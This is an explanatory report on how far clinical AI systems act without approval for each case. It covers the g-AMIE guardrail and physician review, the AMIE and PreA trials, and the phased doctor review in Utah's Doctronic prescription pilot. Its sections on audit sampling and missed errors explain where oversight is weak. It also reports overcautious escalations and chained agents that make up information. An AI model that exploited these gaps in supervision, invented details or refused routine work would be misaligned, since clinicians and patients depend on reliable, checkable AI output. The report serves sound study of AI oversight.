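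In 2013 the FDA approved a simpler sedation machine, Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys, for healthy adults having colonoscopies and similar examinations. It reduced or stopped the propofol when it detected low oxygen or slow breathing, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. The company stopped selling it in 2016.

Automatic control of blood pressure is less advanced, although people control it poorly by hand. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which intensive care nurses took a median of 32 minutes to reach the target with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. In a trial of such drugs, more than two thirds of hourly readings were outside the target range.

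Their own controller uses a standard formula, which also runs cruise controls and some insulin pumps:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here e(t) is the gap between the measured pressure and the target, and u(t) is the rate at which the pump delivers the drug. The first term responds to the current gap. The second adds up past gaps, so the dose keeps growing if the patient responds weakly. The third responds to how fast the gap is changing, and reduces the dose as the pressure nears the target. The three constants K set the weight of each term. A larger first constant brings the pressure to target sooner but risks overshooting.

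In simulations, 90 percent of runs were within 5 mmHg of the target after four simulated minutes. Controlling blood pressure was harder in anaesthetised pigs. With clevidipine, which lowers pressure, the controller kept them on target 94 percent of the time, but with norepinephrine it did so only 57 percent of the time and never settled. The pigs were also undergoing surgery, which disturbed the results, and the study did not compare the controller with a human operator. Sriram and colleagues present the work as proof that the method is feasible, ahead of possible trials in people.

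A clinician supervising such a controller would set the target and limits such as a maximum dose, and would have to take over if the pressure sensor failed. The clinician would have to watch the dose as well as the pressure, because if a patient is bleeding, the controller may hold the pressure on target by giving more and more norepinephrine, and so hide the bleeding for a time. Bainbridge warned about controllers that compensate for a growing fault in this way.

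### Retinal screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices any loss of sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor reading the images. A member of staff photographs both eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

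Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the diagnostic software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre, which worked from more detailed images. The software detected 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those who did not. It could give a result for 96 percent of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the trial's pass marks were set in advance, and the software exceeded them.

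The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. People with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters should see a specialist instead. Even within those limits, the software misses about one in eight patients with the disease, and the clinic cannot tell which ones.

### How language-model agents differ

| | Insulin loop | Retinal screening | Language-model agent |
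|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One drug, adjusted to one measurement | One disease, from photographs | Many steps, often across several record systems |
| Feedback | Within minutes | Often a year, at the next screening | Varies, and may never come unless someone checks |
| Stated limits | Age, type of diabetes, maximum insulin | Age, no earlier diagnosis, image quality | Whatever the developer and the hospital set |
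| Failure | Usually shows up in the glucose readings | Hidden in each case, but at a known rate | Can look just like a correct answer |

The insulin loop gets fast feedback, so the next few doses can correct one that is slightly wrong. Retinal screening has no such protection, and the case for letting it act alone rests on a trial that measured its error rate on exactly the task it would do. Such a trial is harder to run for an agent whose task changes from one patient to the next.

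Agents may also be inconsistent. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use healthcare AI. One, a professor of medicine, described asking a multi-agent system which clinical trials a patient was eligible for: "Sometimes it says four trials, sometimes zero." The paper also cites an experiment in which agents rarely made things up when working alone, but did so at rates approaching 14 percent when connected in a chain, because early errors forced later agents to invent information.

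An agent's task can be broad even when it sounds simple. One interviewee gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of that work undone.

### How far hospitals let agents act

Nearly all the interviewees said current systems need continuing human oversight. One called them "0% autonomous". The agents that had caught on did paperwork, such as writing notes, billing, scheduling and asking insurers for approval. In clinical work, a person still authorised the result. For example, one A2 assistant helped clinicians program deep brain stimulators, which are implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician reviewed the settings before they took effect. Interviewees thought autonomous diagnosis and real-time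 intervention in emergencies were still out of reach.

Retinal screening is a counterexample to the conclusion by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. Their finding is better read as a description of the language-model systems their interviewees knew. They conducted the interviews between August and December 2025, mostly with people at universities and technology companies. Only two participants are listed as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. Practice has also changed since then, most clearly in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot.

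Nurses also report that a system with no authority to act can still direct what people do. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how an AI at a Nevada hospital flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alert was formally only advice, but the hospital's protocol in effect made it an order to give intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

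Alerts also take up time. An intensive care nurse in California estimated that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false, though staff had to check every one. UC Davis Health tried a wearable sensor and dropped it after about a year. One nurse called its alerts vague, and the hospital said the sensor offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions, which nurses used to do. The unit's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse who has worked at Mount Sinai for 37 years told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. The reported saving doesn't show how much of their time that takes.

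## How do doctors check an AI that interviews patients?

The language-model agents now common in hospitals mostly do paperwork. Interviewing a patient is closer to a doctor's own work, because a diagnosis depends heavily on the questions asked. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests what may be wrong with them. In earlier studies with actors playing patients, it did about as well as family doctors, or better.

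But a licensed professional generally has to answer for a patient's diagnosis and treatment. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which the patient receives only if a doctor approves them. This case-by-case approval is A2 on the scale from A0 to A4. It resembles the way doctors oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves while a doctor remains accountable.

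The doctor reviews the case afterwards, so she doesn't have to be free when the patient is. Other services give doctors less flexibility. On the telehealth platform Alan, for example, a doctor has to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

### From interview to draft

The AI consists of three agents, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first asks the patient about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it has enough information to list possible diagnoses. Then it asks questions to help distinguish between them. At the end it summarises the conversation, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will read the transcript.

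A second agent, the guardrail, screens every reply before the patient sees it. It checks for individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The first agent already has instructions not to give such advice, but it may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one, because it was trained to be helpful. When a patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

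Without this screening, the doctor's approval would mean little, because the patient could read a diagnosis in the chat before the doctor had reviewed it. But it is hard to decide what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80 percent of them. The guardrail's judgements matched the final labels about 96 percent of the time.

When the interview is over, a third agent writes a note for the doctor and a draft message to the patient in plain language.

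### The SOAP note and the review screen

The note follows a format that the physician Lawrence Weed introduced in the 1960s and that doctors still learn in training. SOAP stands for its four parts, shown here for an invented patient:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The patient's own account, with medical history and medicines | Pain under the right ribs for two days, worse after meals |
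| Objective | Measurements, examination findings and test results | Temperature of 38.2°C, taken at home |
| Assessment | The likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the reasoning | Probably an inflamed gallbladder, possibly an ulcer |
| Plan | Tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up | Same-day examination, blood tests and an ultrasound scan |

The first two parts are summaries, and the last two require clinical judgement. The agent writes them in that order and bases the assessment on the summary as well as the transcript, so an early omission can distort the later parts. In one test case, the AI overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

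The supervising doctor works on a screen that Vedadi and colleagues call the "clinician cockpit". They designed it with ten outpatient doctors, who each sketched the screen they would want. All ten asked for SOAP notes and for access to the full conversation. The finished screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

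With the transcript beside the note, she can compare them and might spot the missing abdominal pain. But she can't see what the patient would have said if the AI had asked a better question. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a review of AI systems that interview patients, also distinguishes concerns the AI never asks about from concerns the patient mentions but the summary leaves out.

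### The test with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. Actors played each patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor who had recently begun independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving individual advice, and write a SOAP note and a draft message.

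Twenty doctors with more experience then acted as supervisors. They didn't know whether a person or the AI had done the interview, and they were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 doctors rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the supervisors' decisions.

| Share of cases in which | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
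|---|---|---|---|
| The interviewer gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| The leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| The supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| The supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

An AI grader, also based on Gemini, produced the figures for correct diagnoses by comparing each note with the answer written into the case. The human raters also preferred g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses and found its histories more thorough, although it covered only 64 percent of the warning signs that the case writers considered important. g-AMIE and both groups of clinicians had more difficulty with treatment. By the AI grader's count, g-AMIE's plans contained 38.5 percent of the recommended next steps, and the clinicians did slightly worse.

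These results are weak evidence that the AI is better than clinicians. The clinicians worked by text chat, without training for the task, under rules designed for an AI. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions, and many doctors are used to telling the patient what they think. One doctor in the study told a pregnant woman with epilepsy that he would order blood tests to adjust her medicine, before any supervisor had agreed. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of how these professions perform in practice. Actors with scripted illnesses are also easier to interview than real patients, who may be frightened or vague, or have several problems at once.

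The study is more informative about the supervisors. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took them about 40 percent less time than doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. That saving is modest for a system that does the whole interview and all the drafting. The figure also comes from comparing two separate studies, and typing is probably a slow way for a doctor to conduct a consultation.

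The AI's long notes account for some of the reviewing time. The seven supervisors interviewed afterwards described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once.

### What the supervisors added

The supervisors' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases that g-AMIE handled, made them worse in 13, and made no difference to their quality in the other 43. The same supervisors improved the diagnoses in 12 of the doctors' cases and in 10 of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

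Some of this gap is to be expected, because a good list of diagnoses leaves little room for improvement and any change is more likely to harm it. Vedadi and colleagues suggest such a statistical effect. They add that supervisors and raters may have imagined different settings for the same case, such as a family practice or an emergency department, and so disagreed about what a good note would contain. Some of the 13 harmful edits may therefore be differences of opinion.

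The edits improved some parts of the notes other than the diagnoses. Supervisors reliably corrected details that the AI had made up or got wrong. The AI made these errors about as often as the clinicians did. Supervisors tended to improve its follow-up advice but made its choice of tests worse. Many other edits shortened the notes, often by cutting the AI's reasons for its diagnoses.

The raters approved of the supervisor's final decision in 30 of the 60 g-AMIE cases. In 26 they thought the supervisor had not edited the message properly, and in the other 4 they thought there was too little information. Approval rates were lower for the decisions on the clinicians' cases, at 40 and 28 percent.

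The 93.3 percent acceptance rate includes messages that the supervisors had edited first, and in 45 percent of cases they saw a clinically significant reason to change the AI's message. They also accepted messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants at exactly the same rate, even though the leading diagnosis in those cases was correct much less often. A hospital that tracked only how often its doctors approve an AI's drafts would therefore learn little about whether the drafts were right.

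The supervisors probably had too little information and too few options. They had no information about the patient beyond what the AI had, and they couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions. A supervisor who suspected a missed symptom could only request another consultation. When interviewed, supervisors asked for more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or sending someone straight to emergency care. They also had no training in this kind of supervision. Vedadi and colleagues expect training to improve the results, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

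### Studies with real patients

Google's first study of AMIE in a working clinic, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), instead used supervision by exception. A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the chat seemed likely to cause harm. The study recruited 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston, and each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version had no rule against discussing diagnoses, and it told patients what they might have, with disclaimers, before their appointment.

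The watching doctors stopped none of the conversations but spoke up about three. In one they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third they corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to reveal rare dangers. The clinic had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. Live watching saves no medical labour, because a doctor sits through the whole interview.

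The doctor who later saw the patient was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 completed visits, and in 16 of those surveys (27 percent) they said they hadn't had a chance to read either document. The practice's record system was not connected to AMIE, so staff had to email the files. In 57 percent of the other 44 cases, doctors thought the AI interview had definitely or probably changed what they did. The survey doesn't establish whether those changes helped the patients.

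AMIE's first-choice diagnosis matched the final one in 56 percent of cases, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90 percent. Three doctors determined the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's answers. However, many of the clinicians who wrote those records had read AMIE's list, which could have made the final diagnosis more likely to match it. In about half of the cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. Raters who didn't know whether a plan came from AMIE or a clinician judged AMIE's plans to be as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have without AMIE or its supervisors.

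A much larger trial did have a comparison group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two busy hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. PreA interviewed each patient for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

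The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Their consultations then lasted 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, 28.7 percent less than the 4.4 minutes in the usual-care group. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Adding help from staff made no detectable difference.

To check whether specialists were simply adopting the AI's conclusions, Tao and colleagues compared the specialists' notes across the groups. They found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment, which they take as evidence against direct copying. This is somewhat reassuring, but they had deliberately made copying difficult by having specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into the record. Many notes also had blank sections, which makes differences harder to find. The result could equally mean that the AI's suggestions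 had no effect on care, good or bad. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or patients recovered.

An earlier study of real visits compared the AI's recommendations more directly with the doctor's. At a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, a chatbot questions patients and offers the doctor a diagnosis and plan. According to UCSF CODEX's digest of the study, *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, the AI and the doctor agreed in 56.8 percent of 461 visits. Where they differed, raters scored the AI higher 64 percent of the time and the doctor higher 36 percent. The raters knew which recommendations were the AI's, and this may have influenced them. It is also unknown whether the doctors had looked at the AI's suggestions, so a disagreement was not necessarily an override. The doctors did better when new information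 came up during the visit. This fits the g-AMIE results, since the supervisors in that study could not talk to the patient.

None of these studies tested g-AMIE's arrangement, in which a doctor who never meets the patient approves or rejects the AI's draft. They also don't show whether supervisors change what happens to patients. Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical AI agents in general, finds relatively few prospective studies in routine care. Sorin and Klang add that shorter visits and fuller histories don't show that the doctor has understood the patient's main concern any better. They propose asking patients separately what they want to discuss, then checking whether the AI asked about it and passed it on. In the Boston study, two patients had to leave partway through because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking, a pregnancy-related concern in one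 case and a mental health concern in the other.

In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google would compare its conversational AI with standard practice in a larger trial at Included Health, a US provider of virtual care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as ongoing. It also describes newer versions of AMIE for cancer, heart and eye care, which Google has so far tested only in simulations.

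Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, registered a field experiment in China with two AI groups and a control group. In one of the AI groups, the system also drafts a complete medical note with a diagnosis and treatment plan, which the doctor may accept, change or ignore. Comparing the two AI groups should help show whether a finished draft distorts doctors' decisions, one of the outcomes the researchers plan to measure.

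## When can approval of each case be dropped?

In the g-AMIE study, a doctor had to approve each diagnosis before the patient received it. A clinic that wants to stop approving some decisions needs grounds for trusting the AI worker with them. It can reduce the checking in stages as good results accumulate, drop the check only for certain types of case, or write out an argument that the system is safe enough and have someone else judge it. Real schemes tend to combine these methods. Utah's prescription pilot, for example, moves in stages and covers only listed drugs.

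### In stages: Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Doctronic sells video visits with doctors and runs a chatbot that answers health questions. In Utah, its AI may also renew prescriptions under a state programme that temporarily waives particular rules to test an AI product. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

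A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares the prescription with pharmacy dispensing records. Then it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses or tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

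The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the listed drugs low risk. Some are riskier, such as blood thinners. The original list also had flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The state has since removed both, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

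The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase one is A2 on the A0 to A4 scale, and phases two and three are A3. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10 percent of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them. A doctor would see every bad renewal under a full review, though possibly after the patient has collected the tablets, while a 10 percent sample would leave most bad renewals unreviewed.

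The state has also changed how the pilot moves from phase one to phase two. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 cases in total. With about 190 drugs on the list, that averages little more than one case per drug, so a good record on cholesterol tablets could have helped move blood thinners into phase two. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

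The agreement lists what will be measured, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach. Later pilots have stricter requirements. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Nolla Health, which treats acne, needs only 95 percent agreement, but its AI must also never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment. The hard-stop test is valuable because an agreement rate counts a dangerous disagreement the same as a trivial one.

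### The first five months

In Doctronic's early results, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor to review these agreed with about 66 (91 percent) and wanted more information on the other six or so, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the 72, leaving about two that neither approved. The AI escalated the remaining 28 requests, and the reviewing doctors judged about nine of these escalations (31 percent) overly cautious.

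The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The procedure could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A second look at the other 66 cases might have produced some new objections. Both figures fall short of the 98 percent that Legion must exceed, although Legion's narrower list of drugs makes a direct comparison unfair.

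The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so they had a reason to want the pilot to succeed. Like g-AMIE's supervisors, they also relied on information the AI had collected. When they hesitated, they often lacked something the AI could not give them. For example, they asked for confirmatory laboratory results, according to TechTarget.

According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, so perfect agreement is too much to expect. The seriousness of each disagreement also matters, because the same percentage can result from two doctors disagreeing about a harmless renewal or from an AI overlooking a dangerous one. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that after about three months Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between "no risk"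 and "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale of medical risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. This would save patients and doctors time. But the tuned system would escalate fewer cases than the one the doctors had reviewed, so their earlier agreement would be weaker evidence that its decisions were sound.

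### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because the dose may need adjusting or a new side effect or interaction may have appeared. Patients who keep refilling without that judgement could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

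The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals, and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

That last point answered the case for immediate suspension, but not the board's deeper objection, which was to renewals without a doctor's authorisation. Phase one exists to prepare for those renewals. But ordinary practice often falls short of the ideal the board described. According to the policy memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues commonly approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue some refills from dispensing records alone. A fair test would compare the AI with the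 care patients now get, including those who get none because they cannot find a doctor.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months into the partnership, however, the pilot was still in phase one. By then the state had begun an independent review of the results and had set up a joint working group with the board. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

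Meanwhile the state has approved other uses. In October, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) reported that Nolla Health could begin a pilot in which AI issues patients' first prescriptions for acne. Mello had warned that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. Nolla's pilot, however, covers only adults with milder acne and only topical treatments, and two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. A severe adverse event at any later stage returns the system to full review.

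### How much can 250 clean cases show?

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, such errors may still occur, because a rare error can easily be absent from a small sample.

If each renewal independently has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

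(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 250 renewals with no errors put the upper limit on the true error rate at 3/250, or about 1.2 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 250 with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty.

In the renewal clinic, where the AI worker handles eighty requests a day by itself, an error rate of 1.2 percent would mean about one serious error every day. Longer clean runs lower the limit slowly:

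| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | What that rate would mean at 80 renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | One serious error a day |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | One every five days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every two weeks or so |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every four months |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, each limit doubles. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that nobody has changed the system in between.

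Under the original plan, Utah's first two phases would have provided roughly the 1,250 renewals in the second row. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a serious error would cause. It may be plenty for an antihistamine, but for a blood thinner, one dangerous renewal every five days would be intolerable.

Once phase three begins, doctors see only a sample. Suppose five of a month's renewals are seriously wrong and the doctors read a random 10 percent. Each of the five has a 90 percent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all of them is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that the sample includes at least one, which the doctor must still recognise as wrong. At 5 percent, the lowest share the agreement allows, the chance of including one drops to 23 percent. A 10 percent sample would have a 95 percent chance of including a bad renewal only if there were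 at least 29 of them that month.

A random audit is much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If fifty renewals in a month were wrong, a 10 percent sample would contain about five of them and would almost never miss them all. Finding rare errors requires a more targeted search. The agreement adds a worthwhile quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but those are the cases the AI flagged as difficult. The more dangerous errors are likely to be among the renewals it approved without escalating them. A clinic could read more of the approvals that fell close to a limit and check the charts of patients who later went to hospital.

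### By type of case

Moving in stages relies on trust in the whole system growing over time. Another approach is to let the AI decide alone only the cases it handles well enough, and to keep a person on the rest indefinitely. Jia and colleagues propose this kind of delegation, with the cases chosen by criteria set in advance. They apply the criteria to a tool for histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope.

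A tool of that kind might recognise healthy tissue very reliably but have trouble telling one disease from another, so its average accuracy would be a poor guide to which samples need a pathologist's approval. A hospital could let it clear the samples it scored as most clearly normal and send the rest to a pathologist. To justify this, the hospital would need to know how often disease turned up among the samples the tool would have cleared, because no pathologist would see them.

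The best evidence for sorting cases in this way comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or one in which AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

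The developers had set the scores so that each covered roughly a tenth of scans. A hundred scans would therefore need about 110 readings instead of 200, and the trial found a 44 percent reduction in readings. The radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. False alarms were nearly as rare with AI, at 1.5 percent compared with 1.4 percent. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The number of cancers found between screenings is a better measure of what screening missed. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, this was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

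This is much stronger evidence than Utah has, because the trial had a comparison group and followed the women long enough to count missed cancers. But a radiologist still read every scan. MASAI supports removing the second of two human checks when the risk is low, whereas the renewal clinic would remove its only one. The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks on the scans, and the marks may have helped a single radiologist do the work of two.

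If the AI sorts cases by type, a case it misreads may also end up in the wrong group. Some limits avoid this problem because ordinary software can apply them, for example by checking whether a drug is on the list or a patient is under 18. Utah now requires fixed rules of this kind for proposals that involve new prescriptions. "Clinical complexity", one of Doctronic's triggers for escalation, is harder to reduce to a fixed rule.

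Even a perfect rule can't be applied reliably without the right information. The patient described earlier had a normal kidney test in the spring and has since started a second drug, which strains the kidneys. Doctronic's system might find that drug in the pharmacy records or by asking her. But those records contain no kidney tests, and she may not know her latest result.

The memorandum proposes extra conditions for the drugs where such gaps matter most. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would go to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the clinic would need a recent blood test on file. Rules like these would divide prescription renewal into several tasks, with different degrees of autonomy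 for the AI.

### By a written argument

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a safety case to explain why a whole arrangement, including the people in it, should be safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. A run of good results or a list of permitted cases doesn't provide that explanation. Liu and Liu apply the method to clinical AI with their "autonomy safety case", which accompanies their "automation scope of practice", a record of what the system may do.

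For the renewal clinic, the scope of practice might allow the AI worker to renew forty named blood-pressure drugs at an unchanged dose, for adults who have had a kidney test within a year and have started no interacting drug since. It would also name the person who can suspend the service. The safety case would then have to defend a claim such as "these renewals cause no more serious harm than the clinic's present practice". That claim depends on several others, each of which needs its own evidence:

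| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The limits exclude patients who need a new decision | Review by doctors and pharmacists, and past cases of harm from renewals |
| The AI worker applies the limits correctly | Tests on difficult charts, and a long enough run of reviewed cases |
| Someone notices when it fails | Deliberately planted errors, and the audit's measured detection rate |
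| The clinic can stop it in time | Timed drills in which staff suspend the service and contact patients |

Writing the argument out lets people challenge each claim separately. A clinic might have excellent evidence for the second claim and none for the third. The assumptions about people deserve particular suspicion. For example, Air France 447 showed that the A330's safety case relied too heavily on what a startled crew could do.

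Utah's memorandum shows what a safety case looks like in practice, though it is not a full one. The office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. The record might include recent test results, a new diagnosis, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office decided against a strict requirement. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the people the service might help most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they declined.

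The office acknowledged the weak point in its comparison with other ways of getting a refill. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, while the AI has only a text conversation. The pilot mainly covers long-term illness, where past records are most informative.

Two of its other reasons are less convincing. It argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, but the same memorandum calls for laboratory results before some of the listed drugs are renewed. It also relied on doctors reviewing every renewal in phase one. That is a good reason to allow phase one, but it no longer applies once the pilot moves to the next phase, so a safety case for phase three could not depend on it.

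The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework for AI agents in October 2026 that could be used to check arguments for dropping approval of each case. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework starts from the principle that an agent performing clinical functions must have evidence behind it and keep performing well. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

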